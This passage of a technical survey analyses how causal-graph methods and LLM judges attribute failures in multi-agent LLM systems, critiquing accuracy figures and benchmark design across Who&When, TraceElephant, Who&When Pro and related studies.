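Each algorithm-generated log also comes from a different team of agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* explains that CaptainAgent builds a team for each task, with its own prompts and tools. The benchmark's 127 systems are Magentic-One and 126 of these teams. With only one run per team, the method can't estimate how a particular team usually behaves, so it relies on the same relations holding across different teams.

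### The assumptions behind the theorem

Ma and colleagues state a theorem that, under three assumptions, CDC-MAS is asymptotically consistent, meaning that it recovers the true causal structure as the amount of data grows without limit.

The causal Markov property means that, once we know a variable's direct causes, other variables tell us nothing more about it unless they are among its effects. If the collector influences the analyst only through a file, for example, then anyone who knows the file's contents learns nothing more about the analyst's performance from the collector's other behaviour. The joint probability of all the variables then splits into one factor for each:

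$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_i P(X_i\mid PA_i),$$

where $PA_i$ are the direct causes of $X_i$.

Faithfulness is the assumption that variables look independent only when the graph implies it, not because effects happen to cancel. Agent systems may come close to violating this assumption because developers design them to recover from errors. A bad query makes the search results worse, but it may also prompt a second search that improves them. If these effects cancel, the query looks unrelated to the results even though it affects them.

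The paper's main text doesn't define contextual sufficiency, which presumably means that the context vector captures every important common cause of the steps. The usual assumption, causal sufficiency, is that there are no hidden common causes. PyWhy warns that real services may often violate it because network traffic affects several of them at once. Ma and colleagues argue that unrecorded confounders leave traces in the run, but those traces may not be enough to measure the confounders.

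Even with unlimited data, the causal Markov property and faithfulness don't generally determine the direction of every arrow. For example, the chains A → B → C and C → B → A both imply only that A and C are independent once B is known. A log supplies the missing information because it records the order of the steps, and step 7 can't have caused step 3. It is therefore especially strange to reverse arrows that already follow that order.

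### Accuracy

The table compares the method with the three GPT-4o judges from the original Who&When experiments.

| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, whole log | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Judge, step by step | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Judge, repeated halving | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
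| Ma and colleagues | 48.5% | 36.2% | 56.8% | 18.2% |

The method clearly has the best step-level accuracy in this comparison, but at the agent level it trails the whole-log judge on the algorithm-generated logs and is only 1.6 points ahead on the hand-crafted ones. Later methods that don't infer a causal graph reach similar or higher step-level accuracy. MASPrism, for example, roughly matches the causal method on the algorithm-generated logs and is about nine points ahead on the hand-crafted ones.

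The new method and the judges may have been scored on different sets of logs. Ma and colleagues describe using 80% of Who&When for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, which would put about 13 algorithm-generated logs and six hand-crafted ones in the test set. Yet every baseline figure is identical to the one that *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* reports for all 184 logs. If the new method's scores come from the test set, they are based on about 19 logs, while the baselines are based on the whole benchmark. Each hand-crafted log would then account for almost 17 percentage points of the score on hand-crafted logs.

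Ma and colleagues report averages over five runs, but five runs on the same six logs could average 16.7% or 20.0%, not the reported 18.2%. Perhaps the test set changed between runs, or the figure covers more logs than the description implies. Ma and colleagues also report that the main improvements are statistically significant, but if the test set stayed the same, repeated runs can't show whether the advantage would hold on other logs.

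Ma and colleagues take the judges' figures from the setting in which the judges receive the reference answer, and they don't say whether their own method receives it. On the hand-crafted logs, the step-by-step judge did better without the answer, at 8.8%. Compared with that figure, the new method's relative improvement is about 108%, instead of the 159% they report.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time and tested each version on the algorithm-generated logs.

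| Version | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.5% | 36.2% |
| Without causal inversion | 40.7% | 28.1% |
| Without Shapley values | 42.1% | 24.5% |
| Without the context vector | 40.7% | 22.3% |
| Without counterfactual reasoning | 45.6% | 30.4% |

These results are the main evidence for reversing the arrows, but an eight-point drop on 13 logs is a difference of about one log. Reversal might also help the search without producing a correct causal graph. Surprisingly, removing the context vector lowers agent-level accuracy as much as removing the inversion does. As described, the method chooses the agent before it uses the context vector, so the two stages must interact in some way that the paper doesn't explain. The repair experiment in the same paper tests whether the diagnoses are useful, not whether the graph is correct.

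The other benchmark comes from *TRAIL* (2025), which contains 148 runs with 841 labelled errors. Ma and colleagues report a step-level accuracy of 44.6% on its GAIA tasks and 14.3% on its software tasks, and state that this beats all the competing models. But *TRAIL* reports a location accuracy of 54.6% and 23.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge, and 53.5% on the GAIA tasks for OpenAI's o3. The new method does beat the average baseline of 24.8% and 10.5%, but the weak models in that average make it easy to beat. One of the Llama models located no errors in the original experiments.

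TRAIL is also poorly suited to testing this method. Its runs contain an average of 5.7 labelled errors rather than one decisive error each. A single agent produced all the runs on software tasks, so those runs can't test whether the method identifies the responsible agent.

### Lessons from microservices

Engineers have used causal graphs to diagnose microservice failures for years. A typical method learns the graph from measurements such as response time and memory use, then searches it for the service that caused the failure. The evidence that these methods work is much better than for LLM agents, because researchers can inject a fault into a known service and check whether the method finds it.

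*Root Cause Analysis for Microservices based on Causal Inference* (Pham, Ha and Zhang, 2024) tested nine algorithms for learning causal graphs and 21 methods for finding root causes. It scored the learned graphs by F1, where 1 means a perfect match with the true arrows. No algorithm scored above 0.54, even on graphs of ten nodes, and larger graphs were harder. The algorithms had particular trouble with the direction of the arrows. On one set of ten-node graphs, ICALiNGAM scored 0.66 for finding which nodes were linked, but 0.18 when the arrows also had to point the right way.

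Many methods that searched these graphs did little better than picking a service at random. The table gives results for one kind of fault, an overloaded processor, in Train Ticket, a test application with 64 services. The score is the average of five rates: how often the correct service appears in a method's top one, top two, top three, top four and top five candidates.

| Method | Learns a causal graph? | Correct failure time | Failure time 60 seconds late |
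|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 0.07 | – |
| PC-PageRank | Yes | 0.07 | – |
| CIRCA | Yes | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| NSigma | No | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| BARO | No | 0.90 | 0.81 |

NSigma and BARO, which only compare measurements from before and after the failure, did better here than the methods that learned a graph. However, NSigma, like CIRCA, depended heavily on knowing exactly when the failure began.

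A later comparison in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) is more favourable to causal graphs. It used 735 injected failures of 11 types. CIRCA and DoWhy-GCM, both causal methods, ranked the faulty service first 56% and 49% of the time, compared with 19% for BARO and 9% for PC-PageRank. The three non-LLM methods that received a graph of the system's real dependencies still ranked the faulty service first only 5% to 9% of the time.

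Pham also shows how a symptom can look worse than its cause. If a service calls a slow backend nine times in a row, it accumulates nine times the delay. Assuming that the calls vary independently, the caller looks three times as abnormal as the backend even after adjusting for each service's normal variation. His method, CIE, therefore uses measurements from inside each service, such as memory use, and measurements its callers can observe, such as response time. A faulty service should look abnormal on both, while a service that is merely affected should look abnormal only from outside. CIE ranked the faulty service first in 68% of cases without a causal graph. That figure may be slightly optimistic because Pham chose the default settings on the same data. The separation between inside and outside also failed in about a third of cases.

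CIE's accuracy rose to 81% when it used only the first tenth of the measurements after the failure, and BARO's rose from 19% to 46%. Pham suggests that symptoms grow as a fault spreads, so later data make the cause harder to identify.

These methods use far more data than a single agent run provides. Each failure in Pham's comparison has measurements taken every second from the same system, for roughly 6 to 35 minutes before the fault and the same length of time after it. A Who&When log covers a single failed run.

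## How an LLM judge attributes a failure

An LLM judge can work from the log of a single failed run because it draws on general knowledge from its training, for example that a search for a long exact phrase will probably find nothing. The main design choice is whether to show the model the whole log and ask what caused the failure, or to split the problem into many smaller questions. Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, and later papers still use their three procedures as baselines.

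### Three procedures

All three prompts contain the user's task and some or all of the log, and can also contain the reference answer.

| Procedure | What the judge sees in each call | What it returns | Calls for a log of $n$ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | The whole log | An agent, a step and a reason | 1 |
| Step-by-step | The log up to the current step | Whether the current step contains the error, and why | Up to $n$ |
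| Binary search | The whole log, then ever smaller parts of it | Which half contains the error | About $\log_2 n$ |

**All-at-once** is the whole-log judge from the earlier comparisons. In the supermarket run, the judge's input includes the narrow query at step 2, the empty page at step 3 and the false conclusion at step 5, which is enough to trace the failure to the query writer. The judge can still wrongly name the searcher at step 4 because the problem is most obvious there. In a longer log, it can also name the right agent but the wrong step.

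**Step-by-step** gives the judge the task and step 1 and asks whether that step contains the error. If the judge answers no, the procedure adds step 2 and asks again. It stops at the first yes and names the agent acting at that step as the responsible agent. When the judge reaches the query at step 2, it hasn't yet seen the empty page. A query that repeats the user's words exactly may look careful, so the judge may pass it. The procedure never returns to an earlier step, so the judge would then probably report the error at step 4. The procedure can also stop too early. The judge never sees the query if it flags step 1 because the plan doesn't explain how to measure two blocks.

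**Binary search** shows the judge the whole log, asks which half contains the error, and repeats the question on that half until one step is left. Suppose it divides the supermarket run into steps 1–3 and steps 4–5. The visible problem is in steps 4–5, and if the judge picks that half, the search can no longer reach step 2. If the judge correctly picks steps 1–3, it must then choose between steps 1–2 and step 3 without seeing how the run ended, and the empty page in step 3 is an obvious distraction.

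A little arithmetic shows why long logs are hard for the last two procedures. Suppose a step-by-step judge wrongly objects to a harmless step with probability $f$ and recognizes the real error with probability $d$. If $m$ harmless steps come before the error, the chance of naming it is

$$(1-f)^m\,d .$$

With $f=0.1$ and $d=0.8$, this is 58% when three steps come before the error, the average in the algorithm-generated logs of Who&When. It falls to 16% when 15 steps come before the error, about the average in the hand-crafted logs. Binary search finds the error only if the judge picks the right half every time. A judge that picks the right half 80% of the time would find the error in 51% of eight-step logs, which take three choices, and in 26% of 64-step logs, which take six.

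The procedures also differ in how many tokens the judge reads. If a log has $L$ tokens in $n$ equally long steps, all-at-once reads $L$ tokens, binary search reads a little under $2L$, and step-by-step reads $\frac{k(k+1)}{2n}L$ if it stops at step $k$. On the hand-crafted logs, Zhang and colleagues measured 17,106 tokens per log for all-at-once, 34,659 for binary search and 87,720 for step-by-step. Binary search therefore used almost exactly twice as many tokens as all-at-once, and step-by-step used about five times as many. Reading a 52-step log to the end with step-by-step would take about 26 times as many, so the judge must usually have stopped well before the end.

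### What GPT-4o achieved in 2025

The original experiments mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They tested each procedure with and without the reference answer.

| Procedure | Reference answer | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | No | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| All-at-once | Yes | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
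| Step-by-step | No | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Step-by-step | Yes | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | No | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| Binary search | Yes | 44.1% | 24.0% | 51.7% | 6.9% |

All-at-once is the best at naming agents in every column, and step-by-step is usually the best at naming steps. No single procedure achieved both headline figures. The 53.5% for agents is the average of all-at-once's four agent-level scores, and the 14.2% for steps is the average of step-by-step's four step-level scores.

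The step-level scores are very low. On the algorithm-generated logs, all-at-once did slightly worse than always blaming the first step, which *ReCast* found to be right in 16.1% of 124 of these logs. On the hand-crafted logs, each procedure got only two to five logs right (3.5% to 8.8%), which is too few to rank them. If every choice is equally hard, binary search's scores without the answer correspond to a judge that picks the right half only about 55% to 65% of the time.

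Without the answer, the step-by-step method also did worse than uniform guessing at naming the responsible agent in the algorithm-generated logs. Its accuracy was 26.0%, which is below the published baseline too. Perhaps the judge often objected too early and blamed whichever agent was acting.

The reference answer helped most with step-by-step, where the judge assesses each step before seeing its consequences. It raised that method's step-level accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs by ten points. It barely helped all-at-once, and on the hand-crafted logs it didn't clearly improve step-level accuracy. Developers usually have a reference answer only when they are testing a system on questions that someone has already solved, because real users don't supply one.

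Zhang and colleagues also tried a hybrid that first uses all-at-once to name the agent, then asks the judge step by step about only that agent's actions. In the supermarket run, this would find the error if the first stage named the query writer, but not if it named the searcher. On the hand-crafted logs, the hybrid found the labelled step in 12.3% of logs, or about seven. That was the best step-level result on this subset, but the hybrid used 149,177 tokens per log, nearly nine times as many as all-at-once.

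OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, also performed too poorly in these experiments to be usable in practice. Accuracy declined as logs got longer. This is expected for step-by-step and binary search, because a longer log requires more decisions and each one can be wrong. All-at-once doesn't involve a chain of decisions, so its accuracy must have declined for other reasons.

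Allowing a prediction to be off by up to five steps raises the scores, but the increase means little for the algorithm-generated logs, because a guess in the middle of a ten-step log is never off by more than five.

When added up over many failures, however, the judge's predictions identified the agent that made the most errors. An unreliable judge can still do this if its mistakes are spread across the agents. Suppose WebSurfer is responsible for 60 of 100 failures, the Orchestrator for 25 and the coding agent for 15. A judge that is right half the time, and divides its wrong answers evenly between the other two agents, would blame them about 40, 31 and 29 times. The agents are in the correct order, but the differences between them are much too small.

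The order of the agents can change if the judge tends to blame one of them. Suppose it blames the Orchestrator whenever it is wrong about one of the other two agents, and blames WebSurfer when it is wrong about the Orchestrator. The counts become about 42 for WebSurfer, 50 for the Orchestrator and 8 for the coding agent, so the developer would start with the wrong agent. Judging more failures wouldn't correct this bias. The counts also don't show which of an agent's steps need attention.

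### Repeating the experiments

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran the three procedures with GPT-4o on three random halves of each Who&When subset. They also tested the procedures on CORRECT-Error, the larger collection of failed runs. The step-level results are below.

| Procedure | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted | CORRECT-Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 14.8% | 6.9% | 28.4% |
| Step-by-step | 20.6% | 13.8% | 44.5% |
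| Binary search | 22.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |

Step-by-step again did well. Its 13.8% on the hand-crafted logs is clearly higher than in the original experiments, but the improvement could easily be luck, because each half contains only 29 of these logs and the standard deviation between halves was 5.6 points. Binary search is hard to recommend because it did slightly better than step-by-step on one set and far worse on another.

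The best procedure also depends on the model. With Qwen3.5-9B, all-at-once scored higher than step-by-step on the algorithm-generated logs (17.5% vs. 10.6%) but lower on the hand-crafted ones (11.5% vs. 16.1%).

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) repeated the test with the benchmark's own code, which always supplies the reference answer, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. All-at-once found 15.1% of the labelled steps in the algorithm-generated logs and 5.2% in the hand-crafted ones, about the same as GPT-4o. Neither score beat a baseline that uses only a step's position in the log. The similar results from the small and large models suggest that neither got much useful information about the labelled step from reading the log.

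Step-by-step failed in the same test, scoring 4.0% and 3.5%. The code records an error only if the judge's reply opens with a fixed phrase meaning yes, and the small model often answered in another form or found no errors. The scores therefore don't measure how well the procedure could work, and a developer who changes the model should check the raw replies before trusting the result.

### Newer judges

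Newer models attribute failures much better than GPT-4o did. The table gives results from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, published in October 2026. The paper doesn't name the procedure used for these five models, but the scores for smaller models in the same comparison match its step-by-step results.

| Judge | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
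|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best step-level scores are about twice GPT-4o's original best on the algorithm-generated logs and more than four times its best score with a single procedure on the hand-crafted ones. These judges had no training for the task, yet they roughly match or beat the specialised methods from the earlier sections. They still miss the labelled step in about half of the short logs and at least 60% of the long ones.

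The percentages match whole numbers of logs out of 63 and 28, so the test probably used about half of the benchmark. If so, the best judge found the step in only four more hand-crafted logs than the worst, and the order of the models means little. The hand-crafted logs in this test average only 29 steps, so they may be easier than the subset as a whole, unless the paper counts steps differently. Who&When has been public since 2025, so some of the models may have seen its labels in training.

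Each of the five large models found more labelled steps than any of the seven small ones, on both subsets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that a model's size or capability has no clear relation to its accuracy. The conclusion does hold among the small models, which are open and have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. For example, Qwen 0.5B found more labelled steps in the algorithm-generated logs than Qwen 7B did.

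The paper also tested the small models with a method that resembles the hybrid but needs less computation, in which the judge first names an agent and then picks one of that agent's steps. On the algorithm-generated logs, this method had the highest agent-level accuracy of the three prompting methods for six of the seven models, but the highest step-level accuracy for only one. Finding the right agent first didn't make the small models much better at finding the step.

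*ReCast* compares all-at-once and step-by-step judging using the same newer models. The step-level figures below are averages over three runs. TraceElephant's logs include the full input to each agent, which the original Who&When logs often lack.

| Judge | Procedure | Who&When, algorithm-generated | Who&When, hand-crafted | TraceElephant, CaptainAgent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
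| Qwen3.5-27B | All-at-once | 26.6% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Step-by-step | 32.3% | 17.2% | 25.9% | 18.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | All-at-once | 22.0% | 10.3% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Step-by-step | 29.8% | 21.3% | 23.9% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | All-at-once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Step-by-step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% | 15.9% |

Step-by-step scores highest in all 12 comparisons here, though by very little for GPT-5.6 Luna on the hand-crafted logs. This is stronger evidence for the procedure than the 2025 results because the advantage holds across three models and four sets of logs. GPT-5.6 Luna scores well below the related models Sol and Terra in the previous table, but the two papers used different selections of logs and possibly different prompts, so the gap may not be due to the models.

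The best evidence for even newer models comes from *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which tested 13 models as judges on 62 failed runs. In each run, which averaged 66 steps, a single agent handled refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online retailer. As in the all-at-once method, the judge read the whole run, but it had to return a step and one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the run to that step, made the change and let the original agent continue. They then took the success rate with the replacement and subtracted the success rate when the agent repeated its original action at the same step.

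The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra came eighth and Claude Fable 5.1 twelfth, but no difference between any two models remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Five of the 62 failures were too hard for every model.

A strong current judge can therefore often read a long log and find a repair that works. The repair may not address the decisive error, because the test gives credit for any step where a single change makes the run succeed, even if an earlier mistake caused the failure. In the supermarket run, widening the query at step 4 could earn full credit. The choice of step still matters, since forcing one strong model to act at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

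### Who&When Pro

Testing better judges also requires a larger benchmark. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue that more capable agents fail in subtler ways, and that attribution should improve as models do. The original benchmark is too small to measure this well and contains only text tasks. Labeling thousands more logs by hand would be very expensive, so Liu, Xi and colleagues inject errors into successful runs instead.

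They could take a successful version of the supermarket run, replay the plan exactly, and then replace the broad query with an exact phrase. If the run still ends with the right list, perhaps because the searcher tries a wider query, they discard it. If the list is wrong, they keep the run and label the query writer at step 2 as the cause.

This closely matches the definition of the decisive error. The original run shows that a correct action at step 2 can lead to success, so nobody has to guess what would have happened without the error. The steps before it also come from that successful run, which is good evidence that none of them was a serious mistake. In the original Who&When, human annotators had to judge both points by reading the log.

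The label is slightly uncertain because agents behave differently from one run to the next. Suppose half of the injected errors are harmful and make 90% of runs fail, while the other half are harmless but 20% of those runs fail anyway. If the benchmark continues each run once after the injection and keeps the ones that fail, about 18% of the runs it keeps will have failed for a reason other than the injected error. Running each continuation several times would reduce this problem.

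The successful run may also contain an earlier mistake that the agents recovered from. Correcting that mistake and rerunning from there would probably succeed too, because the agents would be unlikely to repeat the artificial error. Under a strict reading of the definition, the earlier mistake would be the decisive one.

The runs in *Who&When Pro* draw on 26 benchmarks covering text, images and video, and include both single agents and teams. Each run has labels for the agent at fault, the step where the error occurred and one of 18 error types, such as perception, planning, checking or coordination. Liu, Xi and colleagues report systematic patterns in how models attribute failures across these media, judging procedures and model families.

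Of the 12,326 runs, 6,257 consist only of text, and most of these are short. *ReCast* reports that they average 5.9 steps and that all 342 coding runs have three. Only the 311 runs in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment are consistently long, with 30 steps each.

*ReCast* tested its three judges on 1,251 of the text runs, so one run changes a score by less than 0.1 percentage points. Picking a step at random was right 25.7% of the time.

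| Judge | All-at-once | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.3% | 63.6% |

When the three models read the whole run at once, two of them did no better than chance, or barely better, but all three found the step more than 60% of the time when they read the run in order.

Much of this advantage probably comes from how the benchmark was made. Step-by-step stops at the first mistake it finds, so it does well when there are few mistakes before the decisive one. Here every step before the error comes from a successful run. With two harmless steps before the error and the same $f=0.1$ and $d=0.8$, the expected accuracy is 65%, close to the actual scores. Natural failures often contain several flawed steps before or around the decisive one, and the same judges found only 17% to 32% of the labelled steps in Who&When.

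It is less clear why all-at-once does so badly on such short logs. The judges may blame the later step where the wrong result becomes obvious, or they may misnumber the steps, but the overall scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

Artificial errors also have patterns that a program can learn. Always picking the first step was right in only 7.4% of the runs, far less often than picking at random, so the errors tend to come later. *ReCast*'s classifier reached 91.4% accuracy after training on 5,006 other runs from the benchmark. When it trained on different data and had to find the natural errors in Who&When, it reached 45.4% on the algorithm-generated logs and 33.3% on the hand-crafted ones. A high score on Who&When Pro is therefore evidence that a method can find a single new error in an otherwise sound run, but its accuracy is likely to be lower on failures that arise naturally.

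## What makes an LLM judge choose the wrong step

In the earlier example of the online table, the analyst may report a missing entry because it made a mistake or because the download was truncated. The outputs can be identical in both cases, so a judge that sees only the outputs has to guess. The Who&When logs leave out much of what the agents received, so judges that read them often have this problem.

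### Missing inputs

TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also records the agents' inputs. A small program between the agents and their language model stores every request and reply, so each step in the log shows the agent's instructions, the messages it could see and any tool results. The benchmark has 220 failed runs: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool use count as separate components. Each run's metadata include the agents' settings and the system's design and code.

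The paper tested how much two judges depend on this information. One reads the whole log at once. The other, an agentic judge, uses tools to list the outputs of all steps and open individual steps in full. Both also received the reference answer.

| What the judge sees | Whole-log judge: agent | Whole-log judge: step | Agentic judge: agent | Agentic judge: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
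| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Without inputs and metadata, the agentic judge's accuracy falls by 12 points in identifying the agent and by 13 points in identifying the step. The step-level drop is over 40% of its original accuracy. Removing text also shortens the log, which should make the judge's task easier, so the missing information may matter more than these drops suggest. The drops from removing each separately don't add up to the drop from removing both, probably because the agents' prompts appear in the inputs and the metadata.

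*Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that developers can't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When logs. That would limit a judge that sees only the outputs to about 79% accuracy, apart from lucky guesses. The best recent judges score far below that, so missing inputs explain only part of their errors.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps. In some of these runs, the decisive error is already in a written instruction from one agent to another. For example, an instruction asks for a new parser but doesn't mention connecting it to the function that needs it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested a multi-stage judge with and without a stage that places such instructions next to the suspicious steps. Removing this stage lowered step-level accuracy by 26.8 points, or 11 runs, in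 41 runs where the decisive error was in an instruction. Accuracy didn't change in 39 runs where the error was elsewhere.

Without the instructions, the judge also chose later steps in the 41 runs, on average 32 steps after the labelled step instead of 24. This is consistent with the judge blaming the agent that carried out a bad instruction. The groups are small, and Zhang, Feng and colleagues describe the comparison as exploratory.

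An agent's written reasoning can matter even more to a judge than the agent's inputs. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 runs of a text-game agent from Who&When Pro. The judges found 56% to 59% of the injected errors, but that share fell by 42 to 46 percentage points when Xu and Gao deleted the agent's reasoning. In these runs, the reasoning often contains the error itself, such as a claim that a book is ready to be placed when the agent hasn't found it. The test therefore shows that judges need to see the mistake, but not how much they need the surrounding context.

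### Early errors and visible symptoms

Even with a complete log, early errors can be hard to find. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step-level accuracy was 8% for decisive errors in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that this is because Magentic-One often explores and revises its plan. If it divides the task badly, the problem may not show until much later, while a late error tends to come with contradictory evidence or a clear failure.

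LLM judges therefore seem to mistake symptoms for causes, as researchers say correlational methods do. But a judge that always named a late step without reading the log would also do better on late errors. The pattern also isn't universal, since accuracy stayed fairly stable across the three parts of the CaptainAgent and SWE-agent runs.

In the log for the dragon question, the judge chose the "file not found" message at step 11 as the cause of the failure, instead of the poor web search at step 3. The log is about 16,000 tokens long, and Ge and colleagues suggest that words such as "Error" stood out, while the search looked harmless. This is plausible, but they didn't reword the message to see whether the judge would change its answer.

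Symptoms also outnumber causes. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. A step was 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. A judge that recognizes bad steps but can't trace them back therefore has many symptoms to choose from. (An LLM decided which mistakes were original and which were consequences, and a second LLM agreed with it only moderately well.)

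Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in each run. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

### Do judges err early or late?

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They restarted a single coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs, 15,576 times in total, to estimate its chance of success from each point. They treated the step with the largest drop in that chance as the decisive one. They then asked four OpenAI models to mark the first mistake in each run.

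| Judge | Before the drop | At the drop | After the drop | Answered "no mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 25 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 24 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 20 | 1 |

The two older models usually chose a step that was too late, while the two newer ones were slightly more likely to choose one that was too early. The judges named the decisive step in only seven of the 188 answers. With a second, weaker coding agent, they named it in 14 of 240.

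Whether the judges erred by choosing a step too early or too late also depended on how the run failed. In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success, and most of the judges' choices (29 of 53) came after it. In the other 30 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, and 46 of the judges' 109 choices came before the largest drop, often at a step that looked like a mistake but did little harm.

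The judges tended to pick the step where the agent stated its wrong idea in full or wrote it into the code, rather than the step where it adopted the idea. Decisive steps often look ordinary. In one run, the agent searched for files at step 6 and turned to the wrong class in the code, and its chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Overall, 81% of the decisive steps only read something and 6% edited a file, but 31% of the steps the judges chose were edits.

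But they rarely picked the first error message. In runs with an explicit sign of failure, such as a crash or a failed test, only 3 of 138 choices were within one step of the first such sign. So the "file not found" case may not be typical, at least for these models on coding tasks.

Shen and colleagues classify 81% of the judges' choices as symptoms, but this figure includes early choices at which the agent's chance of success didn't fall. Only 88 of the 162 choices, or 54%, came after the drop in the agent's chance of success. The position of the drop is also uncertain. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. So some of the judges' apparent errors may be measurement errors. The judges were also looking for the first mistake, which may not be the one that did the most damage.

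*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* shows how much the definition of the decisive step can matter. It uses customer-service runs in which the agent often gives up and passes the customer to a human. The benchmark labels the step where the agent gives up, but GPT-4o tended to choose an earlier cause. A Mistral model had the same difficulty on airline tasks, finding 41% of the labelled steps in one agent's runs and 5% in another's. Explaining the labelling rule in the prompt raised these scores to 85% and 31%. Much of the model's error therefore came from using a different definition rather than from misreading the run.

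### The length of the log and the order of reading

On TraceElephant, all-at-once finds the decisive step more often than step-by-step does, the reverse of the usual result on Who&When. The figures below are for GPT-4o with the reference answer.

| Runs | All-at-once: step | Step-by-step: step | Binary search: step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent | 29.4% | 22.4% | 14.1% |
| Magentic-One | 25.2% | 20.9% | 13.2% |
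| SWE-agent | 29.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| All | 28.1% | 16.7% | 12.9% |

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* suggests that its runs are longer than those in Who&When, so the later prompts in step-by-step are too long for the model to use effectively. The paper didn't test this explanation, and it is doubtful for two reasons. Magentic-One's runs contain hardly more model calls than in Who&When (29.3 compared with 28.8), although CaptainAgent's contain about twice as many (20.5 compared with 9.6). All-at-once also puts the whole log into one prompt, so a limit on length should affect it at least as much.

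*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* used a similar argument to explain the opposite result. It suggested that the step-by-step method does better because models struggle to find specific details in a long input, but it didn't test this explanation either.

The two benchmarks may also differ in which step they label as the cause of a failure. TraceElephant assigns the failure to a later checking step if an agent there should have caught the mistake but didn't. Step-by-step stops at the first mistake it finds, so it would stop too early in such runs. Counting how many of its wrong answers come before the labeled step would test this.

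The *LongRCA Bench* results are also evidence against length as the explanation. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, all-at-once found 7.6% of the labelled steps and step-by-step found 5.3%. The lead of all-at-once was largest in the shortest runs (10 to 63 steps), where the scores were 21.4% and 13.4%, but it should grow with length if long logs favour all-at-once. In runs of 130 steps or more, neither procedure scored above 3.3%.

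The reversal doesn't always occur on TraceElephant either. *ReCast* tested three newer models there, and all three did better with step-by-step. They scored only 4% to 15% with all-at-once, while GPT-4o scored about 23% without the reference answer in the original study. The two studies' set-ups must differ in some important way, perhaps in the prompts or in how much of each step the judge sees. Until someone compares all-at-once and step-by-step under the same conditions, developers should test both on their own logs.

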